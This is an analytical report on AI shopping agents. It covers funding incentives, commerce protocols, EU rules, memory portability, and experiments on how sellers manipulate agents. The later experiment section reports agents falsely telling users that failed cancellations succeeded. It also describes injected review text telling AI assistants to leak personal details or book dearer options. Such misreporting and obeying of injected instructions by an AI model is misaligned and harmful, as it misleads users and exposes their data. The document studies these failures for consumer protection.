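Every way of funding an agent gives its provider some reason to depart from the user's interest. The reason varies with the source of funding, as do the steps of a purchase where it matters.

| Income | What increases the provider's profit | Steps it could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Keeping subscribers while spending little on each task | Searching, and leaving for another agent |
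| Commission | More and dearer purchases from sellers who pay | Deciding whether to buy, ranking, refunds |
| Advertising | More occasions to show advertisements that people click | Clarifying the request, ranking, finishing the task |

Subscriptions best align the provider's interests with the user's. A provider that charges $20 a month earns the same whichever television the user buys, or if they buy none. But each search uses computing time that the provider pays for, so it saves money if its agent stops after comparing five shops, even when the twentieth has the best price. The provider also profits when leaving is inconvenient, for example because the agent has learned so much about the user.

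Even a uniform commission gives the provider a financial interest in what the user buys. At 4%, the provider earns $36 on a $900 television and $24 on a $600 one, but may earn nothing from advice to repair the old set for $100. If the commission follows the final price, OpenAI also loses $12 when a dot gets its user $300 back, as in OpenAI's own example. One refund is too small to matter to OpenAI, but a rule about how often dots look for refunds would affect millions of refunds.

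OpenAI said that the Instant Checkout fee did not affect prices for users. That may well be true of an individual order, because the shop set one price for everyone. But if a shop paid a 4% fee on half of its sales, it would probably raise all its prices a little, and people who never use an agent would help cover the fee.

Advertising has a subtler effect on answers, because users have more reason to look at an advertisement when the answer above it is vague. If ChatGPT recommends exactly the right kettle and links to the cheapest shop, the user has little reason to look at the advertisement. Search Engine Land suggested that advertising to people looking for products could become even more important to OpenAI if the sales happen elsewhere, which is roughly what followed in 2026.

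Advertising also works poorly with agents that complete purchases themselves. An advertisement has to reach a person, and someone who has delegated the weekly shop may not look at a screen. OpenAI could then charge the user, charge a commission or sell advertisers some influence over what the agent buys. Selling influence would break its promise about answers, at least in spirit.

The problem has not arisen yet, because dots are for paying customers and the Plus and Pro plans carry no advertisements. But nearly 100 million people, about one in 12 weekly users, paid for ChatGPT by the end of September 2026, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday".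 Most of those people will not pay $20 a month. Meta, which has the same problem with Muse, plans to take a cut of transactions.

### Two open standards for agent purchases

OpenAI and Stripe worked with some large merchants to develop the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which gives agents and shops a shared format for products, orders and payments. ChatGPT sends the order details to the shop's system, which accepts or declines the order and charges the customer through the shop's usual payment company. In March 2026 OpenAI extended the protocol to product data and promotions, so it remained in use after the checkout it was built for ended.

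Google's equivalent is the Universal Commerce Protocol. *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and made it compatible with several existing standards, including the Model Context Protocol and the Agent Payments Protocol.

OpenAI published its protocol as open source, so other companies can use it without joining ChatGPT. Sacra's *Stripe powers agentic checkout in ChatGPT* reports that the protocol also works in Microsoft's Copilot. The founding companies still have an advantage. Sacra points out that Stripe is helping to define how an agent proves whom it acts for and gets permission to buy. A shop that already uses Stripe can turn on agent payments with as little as one line of code, while a shop that uses another payment company can keep it but has more work to do.

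A merchant can support both protocols, and large ones evidently want to, since all five partners Google names have also worked with OpenAI. Small shops can too if their software supplier does the work, as Shopify does for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Rinehart expects that agents may eventually translate between protocols and pick one for each transaction, so he opposes governments endorsing a single standard now. His position seems sensible while nobody knows which standard will work best.

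But an agent with most of the users would have power over shops whichever protocol they used. Suppose ten agents and every shop use the same open standard, and one agent has 80% of the users. A shop that this agent leaves out would lose 80% of the orders it would get through agents, just as it would under a closed standard. Similarly, Google dominates search even though the web runs on open standards.

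The day after OpenAI released the protocol, Goldman (2025) similarly argued in *How OpenAI and Stripe’s latest move could blow up online shopping* that other platforms could adopt it, but shops would mainly want to sell through ChatGPT because of its popularity. Anyone could download the protocol, but OpenAI kept control over which shops could sell through ChatGPT by requiring them to apply.

Open standards help the other nine agents. A start-up can reach millions of products on its first day without negotiating with each shop, which removes one of the largest costs of entering the market. This makes competition between agents possible, but the standards do little to bring it about, because a start-up still has to win users away from ChatGPT and get permission from shops that block agents.

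### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law on how online services must deal with illegal content and other harms. It puts additional duties on very large online search engines, and the European Commission added ChatGPT to that category on 31 August 2026. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were in this category before. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that OpenAI supplied the 159.1 million figure itself and that the Commission has not endorsed the method behind it. The figure is more than three times the threshold, so even a large error would hardly affect the designation.

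OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the additional duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe the main ones:

- OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of its service, such as harm to elections, public health or children, and take measures to reduce them.
- Independent auditors must examine whether it complies.
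- It must publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows.
- It must give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, and other researchers access to whatever is already public on its interface.

The record of advertisements could make OpenAI's promise about answers much easier to test. Researchers could use it to see when a shop had advertised and check whether unpaid answers mentioned the shop more often in those weeks, without the shop's cooperation. The risk assessment must consider fundamental rights, including consumer protection, so researchers could argue that it should cover skewed product recommendations. However, commissions are not advertisements, and the public record need not include them.

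It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it searches the web to answer some requests but not others. The figure of 159.1 million includes only people who use the search function. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election, where a request to list the candidates should fall under the DSA but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

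Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that conversations could still be covered, because OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", which may include the chat function. The assessment could then cover how the model selects and ranks what it shows, even when the user did not ask for a search.

The question also applies to dots. A dot that looks for a cheaper internet contract is searching the web, so that task should be covered. The argument is weaker when the dot then cancels the old contract and signs up for the new one. OpenAI brought dots to Europe three months after the designation and weeks before the duties begin, so its first risk assessment will be an early sign of which of these tasks it considers covered. ChatGPT Wallet is not yet available in Europe.

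OpenAI faces fines of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue if it breaks these rules, which require it to examine and reduce risks. Unlike the Android decision, however, the DSA does not oblige OpenAI to admit a rival's agent to ChatGPT, connect a shop that has applied, or let a user's dot pay through another company's wallet.

The Digital Markets Act could impose such duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that designating ChatGPT under the Act "no longer looks far-fetched" now that the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine, although the test would be more demanding than the one ChatGPT has just met.

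## What a user loses by changing assistants

An assistant becomes more useful as it learns about a person, which also makes it harder to replace. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may have told it about a nut allergy, the children's shoe sizes and the narrow cupboard where the dishwasher goes. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* observes that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep its memory and their old chats. Google and Anthropic now offer tools that can import many of the facts a rival assistant has stored, but not the log-ins and permissions an agent needs to act.

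### What builds up, and what can move

ChatGPT's memory draws on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Memory can also affect web searches. If someone asks for a restaurant, ChatGPT may add a remembered location or diet to the query, which can change which businesses they see.

Some of what an assistant stores about a user is inferred. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini uses past chats to generate "personalized insights". For example, an assistant might infer that a person who has rejected three loud dishwashers would pay extra for a quiet one, even if they never said so.

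An agent that carries out tasks also accumulates access to the user's accounts. Gemini Spark, a test feature that carries out tasks for the user, has a remote browser that stores the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites. Spark also keeps schedules and running tasks. Google Pay and Google Wallet record what the user buys through Gemini.

The table below is based on the export and import guides of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "No" means none of these guides describes a way to do it.

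| What builds up | Can the user export it? | Can a rival import it? | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | Yes | Yes, as pasted text | Details that the new assistant drops |
| Inferred preferences | Partly, by asking the old assistant | Partly, as pasted text | Whatever the old assistant leaves out |
| Conversation history | Yes, as a file | Gemini can | Old chats they could have continued |
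| Connected accounts | No | No | Time spent logging in to each one again |
| Payment details | No | No | A few minutes per card |
| Standing permissions | No | No | Spending limits and rules they had refined |
| Unfinished tasks | Only the chats about them | No | Refunds, bookings and searches in progress |

Exporting log-ins is risky because anyone who stole a file with working cookies could get into the user's accounts. It is safer for the user to log in again, give the new agent its own permissions, and then revoke the old agent's, so part of the work of switching is needed for security.

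Unfinished tasks are harder to transfer than chat records. An exported chat may show that a shop owes the user €80, but the new agent does not automatically pursue the refund. Someone with several such tasks will probably put off switching until they are finished, and by then the current agent may have started others.

### Moving a memory by copy and paste

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes how a person brings their memory to its assistant, Claude:

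1. Claude supplies a prompt asking the old assistant to list everything it has stored or learned about the user.
2. The user pastes the prompt into the old assistant and copies the answer.
3. The user pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the main points and stores them as separate entries for the user to review.

Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* advertises that a user can import what another assistant remembers about them in under a minute. But the import feature is experimental, and Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, such as shoe sizes, though a programmer's preferred tools should transfer well.

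Gemini uses a similar prompt and can also import whole conversations. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can upload ZIP files of up to 5 GB and continue their old chats in Gemini. But OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says that an export can take up to seven days and that the download link expires after 24 hours. Google's import may take another day.

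Anthropic's prompt includes an instruction not to omit anything, but the old assistant writes the list, and the user can't easily check whether it is complete. Even ChatGPT's own memory summary omits some details that ChatGPT can use. The old assistant's provider also has little reason to improve the list. Importing the full conversations reduces this problem, because the new assistant can draw its own conclusions from them.

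Google launched its Gemini import tools on 26 March 2026 (MacRumors, *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT*, 2026). They were not available at first in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area (Google, *Make the switch*). The British rollout began on 29 April (PPC Land, *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users*), and the tools reached Germany that spring (heise online, *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features*). Google was still promoting them in November (Google, *ICYMI*, 2026).

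Companies trying to catch up with ChatGPT have a clear incentive to build import tools. OpenAI has less to gain from them, and its guides to memory and exports describe no equivalent for people arriving from Gemini or Claude. Even transfers between two ChatGPT accounts are limited. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* says a user can upload old conversations as reference material for one new chat, but memories, custom instructions and settings stay behind. A ChatGPT user can therefore take more to Gemini than to a second ChatGPT account. Anthropic does not support moving exported data between personal accounts either, according to its *Export your Claude data*.

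A common file format would make it easier to move between any two assistants, and a small project called Portable AI Memory has proposed one. The project's *Anthropic / Claude* reports that a Claude export from February 2026 contained a separate file of memories, but that Anthropic did not support the common format.

### What EU law entitles a user to

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to data portability. They can get their data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format and pass it to another company. The right covers only data that the person has "provided" and that the company processes automatically, on the basis of the person's consent or a contract with them.

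*Guidelines on the right to data portability under Regulation 2016/679*, endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy authorities, interprets "provided" in Article 20 broadly. The word covers what people type and what a company observes, such as their searches and location. It does not cover inferences the company makes from this data, such as a credit score. The user can therefore take the messages in which they rejected three loud dishwashers, but Article 20 does not entitle them to the inference that they would pay extra for a quiet one.

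The right of access in Article 15 goes further. It is meant to let people check that a company holds accurate data and uses it lawfully (EDPB, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *New EU guidance on GDPR right of access open for public consultation* reports that the EDPB's draft guidance covered inferred data and required companies to hand over the actual data instead of a summary. On that reading, ChatGPT's memory summary would not fully answer an access request.

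Article 15 of the GDPR doesn't require a format designed for transfer to a rival. The format matters less now than when the law was written, because a language model can read an ordinary document. A user could request their inferred preferences under Article 15 and give the reply to a new assistant. The reply may take a month, or up to three if the request is complex. There may also be nothing to hand over if the old assistant infers preferences from past chats each time instead of storing them.

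Data rights under the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act cover only part of a move to a new assistant. The GDPR lets people obtain their data, but it does not require the new provider to import it or the old one to hand over a task in progress. The Digital Markets Act adds a right to continuous data transfer, but only from designated gatekeepers.

### How much steering a user will tolerate

A user gains by leaving an assistant when

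**yearly loss from steering × years of use > switching cost.**

The most the old provider can take each year before the user would save money by leaving is the cost of switching divided by the number of years the user expects to keep the new assistant. If switching costs €600 and the user expects to keep the new assistant for two years, that is €300 a year, or €1.20 per purchase for someone who makes 250 purchases a year.

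Suppose €500 of the €600 comes from teaching the new assistant what the old one had learned, and €100 from reconnecting accounts and setting permissions. An import tool that moved the memory perfectly would cut the switching cost to €100, and the provider's limit would fall to €50 a year, or €0.20 per purchase. Even users who never switch would benefit, because the provider would have to treat them better to keep them. Existing tools move memory imperfectly, so their effect is probably smaller.

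The loss also depends on how much the rival assistant steers its users' purchases. If that steering costs them €1 a purchase, the old provider can take €2.20 a purchase before a user with €600 of switching costs gains by leaving. Import tools therefore protect users best when at least one provider steers very little.

All of this assumes that the user can see how much the provider is taking from them. If they notice only half of it, the provider can take twice as much before they think leaving is worthwhile.

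| Share of the loss the user notices | Limit per purchase if switching costs €600 | Limit per purchase if switching costs €100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €1.20 | €0.20 |
| 50% | €2.40 | €0.40 |
| 10% | €12.00 | €2.00 |
| 0% | None | None |

If the user notices nothing, they have no reason to leave, however cheap leaving is. The limit that switching places on the provider disappears. (Other limits remain, since a user may give up on an agent that chooses obviously bad products.)

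The steered agent described at the start costs its user €4 a purchase, or €2,000 over two years. Leaving would save the user €1,400 after switching costs of €600. But a user who noticed only a twentieth of the loss would estimate it at €100, and leaving would not seem worthwhile even with a perfect import tool.

Import tools could also make steering easier to notice, because users can compare two assistants' recommendations more fairly when both work from the same memory. Without the import, the second assistant might give a different answer only because it had no record of the narrow cupboard.

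Switching assistants tends to get harder as the user connects more accounts and hands over more tasks. A provider could therefore treat new users well and start steering them only after a year or two. It could also use the number of connected accounts to estimate how difficult leaving would be for each user, and steer the most dependent users the most. A test with new accounts would miss both practices.

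### What an ordinary model can do with a person's own data

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how quickly a new assistant could become useful. In its experiment, 15 people downloaded their data from Amazon, Google and Twitter/X, removed or obscured sensitive details, and gave the data to agents built on Claude Code, a general tool from Anthropic. Nobody trained a model specially for the task.

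The first test was to predict what people would buy on Amazon. The agent saw a year of someone's activity and ranked a list of products. The list contained everything the person bought in the following three months, mixed with 40 other products from related categories. In one version the agent had only Amazon data, while in the other it also had searches, shopping activity and viewing history from Google and YouTube, except for the last week before the predicted period, which might have revealed the purchases. Wang and colleagues repeated this at three-month intervals, for 351 tests in total.

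In the second test, the agent recommended 20 YouTube videos to each participant, ten based on their known tastes and ten on interests they had not shown on YouTube. Participants said whether they wanted to watch each video, without knowing which data the agent had used.

| Result | One platform's data | Combined data |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: at least one real purchase in the top five | 86.6% | 90.0% |
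| Amazon: share of real purchases in the top five | 60.1% | 63.9% |
| YouTube: wanted videos, all recommendations | 53.3% | 61.6% |
| YouTube: wanted videos, known tastes | 61.5% | 64.6% |
| YouTube: wanted videos, new interests | 45.3% | 58.3% |

The combined data helped most with new interests, where the share of wanted videos rose by 13 percentage points, probably because someone's purchases can reveal a hobby that is missing from their YouTube history.

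The gain on Amazon was small, equivalent to about 12 more successes in 351 tests. The differences were statistically significant, but the tests came from only 15 people, about 23 each, so they are weaker evidence about the wider population than tests from 351 people would be. The experiment compared the agent with a single-platform version of the same kind of agent, which had less data, and not with Amazon's or YouTube's own recommendation system. Amazon can learn from millions of other customers, and Wang and colleagues accept that one person's data does not replace this.

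An agent with no previous relationship with the user put a real purchase in its top five 86.6% of the time, using just a year of data from one shop. This may be the most encouraging figure for someone thinking of changing assistants. The 40 other products may have been easy to rule out, so a real shopping trip would be harder. Still, the result suggests that a new agent can learn a lot in a day from records that exist outside the old agent.

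Wang and colleagues argue that only the user can combine data across companies, because competitors will not share it. This is less true when one agent handles most of a person's transactions, because its provider also sees purchases from many shops and would have much of the advantage that the experiment gives to users. If the agent kept the only full record of those purchases, the user would have to export it to give a rival the same advantage.

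### Reasons to doubt the lock-in

An assistant's memory may matter less than providers suggest. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* points out that chatbots work perfectly well without knowing a person's preferences or past chats. A new assistant may be as good as the old one from the first message when the user asks about tax or a recipe.

Grush (2026) argues from experience in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* that a long memory can make an assistant worse. An assistant that remembers the narrow cupboard in its user's old home will keep suggesting small dishwashers after the user has moved. Losing that memory partly benefits the user. But Grush also finds that a new assistant usually needs a lot of information before it gives the responses he wants.

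A new agent can get some of that information from the user's connected accounts, such as years of receipts in their email and appointments in their calendar. It then has less to ask, which shortens the period of worse service, though the user still has to trust another company with their email.

People can also avoid a sudden switch by using several assistants. There are few good public figures on how many people do this, and the user counts that companies report don't show how many users they share with rivals. Someone who uses several chatbots may also still rely on a single agent for transactions. For example, they might ask Claude about a spreadsheet and Gemini about a holiday, but let ChatGPT do all their buying.

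The import tools make it easier to keep a second agent ready. When a person uploads a newer export, Gemini adds the new conversations and overwrites the earlier copies, so they could update it every month. Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* describes automatic exports from Gemini, which can go to storage services such as Dropbox. These copies would also help someone whose provider had suspended their account, although they would still have to reconnect everything.

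### The risks of moving everything

A full export puts years of private conversations in one file. OpenAI requires people who export from ChatGPT's settings to download the file from the same account. This protects the download link, but not the copy saved on a laptop. The user can delete that copy after importing it into the new assistant, but may forget to.

Moving also leaves the data with two companies unless the user deletes it from the first. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. Those chats may describe the illness of a friend or the divorce of a colleague who did not agree to the transfer. Under the EU guidelines on portability, the new provider may not use other people's data for its own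 purposes, which is hard to reconcile with training on it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that combining a person's data at one AI company could be worse than leaving it scattered across platforms, because that company would know more than any single platform did. They expect models that run on the user's own device to solve this eventually. Until then, a person can reduce the risk by importing only what the new agent needs. For example, a shopping agent needs a record of the person's nut allergy, but not two years of conversations about their marriage.

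An imported memory can also carry the old provider's influence. If an assistant has steered someone towards one brand for two years, their records will show that they keep buying it. A new assistant, even an honest one, may conclude that they like the brand and go on recommending it. Claude's separate entries let the user delete such a preference, but only if they realise that it came from the old assistant.

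## Experiments on sellers and platforms that influence a buyer's agent

An agent can serve its user badly even if its provider is honest, because shops and marketplaces control most of what the agent sees. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how far sellers and platforms can exploit this. They mostly used simulated shops, where they could change one thing at a time.

### The advantage of being first

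*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, the agents of 100 customers each looked among 300 businesses for the restaurant or contractor that met all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the ideal result.

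The agents, however, accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely chose the third. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but the customer loses out when a better one arrives later. It also rewards businesses for replying fast instead of charging less. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

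A business's place in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, whatever their order.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found a much stronger effect of position on a shop's page. They showed agents eight products in two rows of four, shuffled the products many times, and asked for something good for a typical person. All three models chose more often from the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the left, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product that got 4.5% of sales in the bottom right corner would have got about five times as many in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect. However, the request was vague and had no right answer, so position probably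 had more influence than it would have with a precise request.

Labels also affected what the agents chose. If agents would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" tag lowered that to 8% or 9%, while an "Overall Pick" badge from the marketplace raised it to between 20% and 43%. A marketplace could therefore promote its own products by giving them the badge. Sellers could also gain by rewriting their product descriptions. When a second AI, instructed not to invent features, rewrote the description of one product at a time, the product's share rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, once by almost 24 percentage points.

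Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this kind of influence in money. They added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of two matched products, then raised its price until agents chose it only half the time. For each of six such additions, agents chose the product with the added text at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a €600 dishwasher, that would be about €10 to €128. Some of this influence may be reasonable, since popularity is weak evidence of quality, but the agents could not check the claim. Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were fairly old by then.

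### The same shop with and without promotion

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test because each purchase has a right answer. It uses nine simulated marketplaces for things like groceries, holiday lodgings and trainers. Each of its 52 tasks has about 70 products, exactly one of which meets all the user's requirements and is best on every preference the user stated.

The agents did each task in two versions of the marketplace. One was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques to favour six products chosen at random from those that were not the best. The products, prices and facts were the same in both versions, and the techniques contained no false statements.

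Across five models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the other version. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 91.0% to 53.8% at its low reasoning setting. Li and colleagues also tested each technique separately on this model in their general shop, with 60 runs for each row below.

| What the shop adds | Runs in which the agent bought the best product |
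|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Sponsored products near the top | 63% |
| A ranking that puts favoured products first | 75% |
| Drip pricing: part of the price appears only later | 83% |
| Pre-selected extras, bundles or upgrades | 90% |
| Discount badges and deal labels | 93% |
| Extra steps to reach other choices | 95% |
| Trust badges and more prominent reviews | 97% |
| Low-stock and popularity notices | 98% |
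| All eight | 52% |

Sponsored placement alone caused most of the harm, so the main result does not depend on combining an unrealistic number of tricks. Badges had strongly influenced the models of 2025 but had little effect here, probably because these users had said exactly what they wanted.

In another test, agents looked at an inferior product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. When Li and colleagues moved it to a sponsored slot near the top, agents looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Agents had usually looked at the product before the move, so its new position must have changed how they compared it with the others.

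Li and colleagues read 200 runs and traced the failures to three behaviours. Agents stopped searching too early, treated an incomplete price as final, and assumed priorities the user had not stated. If a user wanted a light laptop with long battery life, for example, the agent usually favoured whichever quality the user had mentioned first.

Stopping early did the most harm in a large shop. When the shop had 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of neutral runs. In the 50 runs with promotion, it never bought the best product and always stopped on the first page.

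These figures measure the harm when a marketplace's interests conflict with the user's. They don't measure how often that happens, because the promoted products were by design never the best ones, whereas real advertisers sometimes do sell the best product.

### Do newer models still favour what comes first?

Sellers' techniques do influence buyers' agents, though the effect is shrinking in small shops. When the general shop used all eight techniques and the models ran at low reasoning effort, GPT-5 never bought the best product, GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 52% of the time. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 90%. These models came out within a year of each other, so their successors may well do better.

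People also favour what comes first, often more than agents do. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people, and although they were less likely to inspect products further down the list, this effect was smaller than in people. They inspected products in the middle least. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) likewise reports that most models had little position bias when choosing songs from a list, and less than people had. A skewed ranking may therefore do less harm to someone who lets an agent shop than it would if they browsed themselves.

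These newer tests used lists, while Microsoft's agents received offers one at a time, so they don't show whether current agents still accept the first offer. But stopping on page one of 88 looks like much the same behavior.

A provider can correct much of this. Li and colleagues made the agent write down the user's request before browsing and gave it a tool to check, before buying, that it had searched enough and knew the full price. In the general shop, these changes raised the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 12% to 67%, while similar guidance given only as written instructions raised it to 30%. In the large shop, the changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 0% to 80%. But the improved agent took 2.6 times as long in the general shop, and a provider that charges a flat subscription would have to cover the cost of the extra time itself.

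### Personal details, questions and cancellations

A personal agent can buy the right thing and still disclose its user's income or passport number. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) tested for such failures in 192 simulated bookings, from flights to babysitters. The user told the agent to take the cheapest option that met their requirements, stay within budget, share only what the service needed, and ask before sharing two particular details. Liu ran each booking in a plain version and in nine variants, each of which changed one thing on either the user's side or the platform's.

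An agent could avoid most mistakes by asking the user about every step, but then the user might as well make the booking. Liu therefore counted unnecessary questions separately. A simple program written for the test got every booking right without asking any unnecessary questions. Another that always asked was equally reliable but averaged about two unnecessary questions per booking. This suggests that a faithful agent needs very little of its user's attention beyond the questions the user's own rules require.

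The 17 downloadable AI models tested had success rates ranging from 2% to 82% of bookings. The best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, asked roughly one unnecessary question per 33 bookings. More reliable models generally asked fewer unnecessary questions, while weak ones asked many and forgot the required ones. Even in the plain version, agents sent a detail without getting the consent the user required in 22% of runs. The service needed the detail in nearly all of these cases, so the agent's mistake was failing to ask the user, not choosing the wrong recipient.

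| Change on the platform's side | Resulting failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form adds two "recommended" fields | Agent sends a detail the service doesn't need | 2.4% | 58% |
| Review tells AI assistants to pass on two details | At least one reaches the seller | 0.7% | 41% |
| Review tells AI assistants to book a dearer option | Agent books it | 12% | 33% |
| Dearer option gets a countdown and scarcity notice | Agent books it | 11% | 14% |
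| Dearer option moves to the top with a "Sponsored" label | Agent books it | 11% | 12% |
| Form pre-selects an extra the user doesn't want | Agent buys it | 0% | 11% |

The first row is the most worrying because any seller can add two boxes to a form. In 24% of runs with the longer form, the agent sent sensitive information, such as a health condition or a Social Security number. A human shopper might do the same, but a personal agent has all of these details available to send.

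Agents handled outdated entries in their memory of the user well. But when their memory showed that the user was undecided about a requirement and wanted to be asked, they asked in only 46% of runs.

Sponsored placement had little effect in Liu's experiment, although it had done great damage in CAVEAT. Liu's agents saw only six options, all with their prices, and had a clear rule for choosing, whereas CAVEAT's agents had to decide when to stop looking. These differences in setup probably explain much of the difference in results, but Liu did not test this.

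Liu also had agents cancel subscriptions on sites that offered a discount or a pause instead. When the user's instructions included a sentence ruling out such offers, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that sentence, agents accepted in 168 of 1,343 attempts, and three of the 17 models accounted for nearly all of these. Cancellation failed in 440 attempts in total, and in 184 of these the agent told the user it had succeeded, so the user would unknowingly keep paying.

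Liu tried two remedies, a checklist for the agent and a filter that removed promotions, reviews and optional fields. On the two models tested, neither raised success by more than nine percentage points. Most of the 17 models are fairly small, and Liu ran them with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the leading commercial agents would probably do better.

### What happens once sellers adapt

In all of these tests, the sellers' prices stayed the same however well the agents shopped. Real sellers would respond if many customers began to avoid hidden fees. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated this response in a car-rental market with 200 customers and six companies, all played by AI models.

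The companies charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80 to provide, and made up the difference with two fees: up to $15 for returning the car without refuelling, and up to $12 for a pre-selected extra that an assistant could cancel online. Half of the customers received an assistant, and a fixed tenth never had one. Huang and Xiao ran each of 30 markets with and without assistants, and with companies that either could or could not change their terms.

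Assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day when companies could not react, and $8.70 when they could react. About $5.00 of the $8.70 came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from avoiding taxis, which customers without an assistant had to take on the 15% of days when they failed to complete a booking.

Economic theory suggests that people without assistants might pay more as a result. If customers who pay hidden fees subsidise those who avoid them, more avoidance raises the basic price for everyone. A simpler model with fixed rules predicted that customers without an assistant would pay an extra $3.60 a day. In the full simulation the extra cost was $0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from –$0.60 to $1.30, so it may have been zero.

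Companies raised the daily rate by $4.40, but they also began to drop the fees. The share of rentals on which customers without an assistant paid for the unwanted extra fell by 30 percentage points. The extra cost up to $12, so this saved them up to $3.60 per rental on average, and the remaining fees fell too. Together these savings roughly offset the higher rate.

The outcome depended heavily on how the companies behaved. When Huang and Xiao replaced only the model playing the companies, most fees disappeared. A company could also hinder cancellations by accepting them only by phone. Assistants that could act for their users cancelled the extra in time on 97% of rentals without this restriction, but on only 13% with it.

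The simulated customers also behaved oddly. They read the terms on 83% of days, whereas field research found that at most 1% of real shoppers open them. Even so, the simulated customers cancelled the extra in time on only 36% of rentals. The design probably overstates the benefit to assistants' users in two ways. Companies could not tell who had an assistant, whereas a real shop that can detect agents, as Amazon does with Muse, could charge them more or obstruct only them. The assistants' provider also took no commission, and a real commission would come out of the $8.70 or the sellers' income.

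### When everyone's agent makes the same mistake

If most people use the same agent, a seller needs to find only one weakness to reach most buyers. Suppose a market has a million buyers, a trick that fools one agent costs €50,000 to develop, and the seller earns €1 from each user of a fooled agent. If all the buyers use the same agent, the seller spends €50,000 and earns €1 million.

| Agents in the market | Users of each | Income from fooling one | Profit |
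|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €950,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | €10,000 | –€40,000 |

A seller could feasibly try hundreds of versions of a product description on one agent, but would do better to improve the product if there were 100 agents.

Concentration changes the risk even if sellers try no harder than before. If a million buyers use agents that each have a 20% chance of falling for a given trick, the trick misleads 200,000 buyers on average, however many agents there are. With a single agent, there is a 20% chance that the trick misleads all the buyers. With ten equally popular agents that fail independently, the chance that it misleads at least half of the buyers is about 3%. An honest shop that can survive losing a fifth of its customers for a month may not survive losing all of them.

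Harmless quirks can cancel out in a similar way. If shoppers were split evenly among the three models Allouah and colleagues tested, the models' preferences for the left, middle and right of the page would partly offset each other, whereas if everyone used Claude Sonnet 4, products in the middle of the top row would get an undeserved advantage on every sale.

But real agents do not fail independently, so using several protects buyers less than these figures suggest. In CAVEAT, agents bought one of the six favoured products in 1% of neutral runs and 63% of runs with promotion. All five models shifted towards those products, even though each came from a different company. A trick that works on many models would make even the case in the last row of the table profitable, and ten agents built on the same model would offer little more protection than one.

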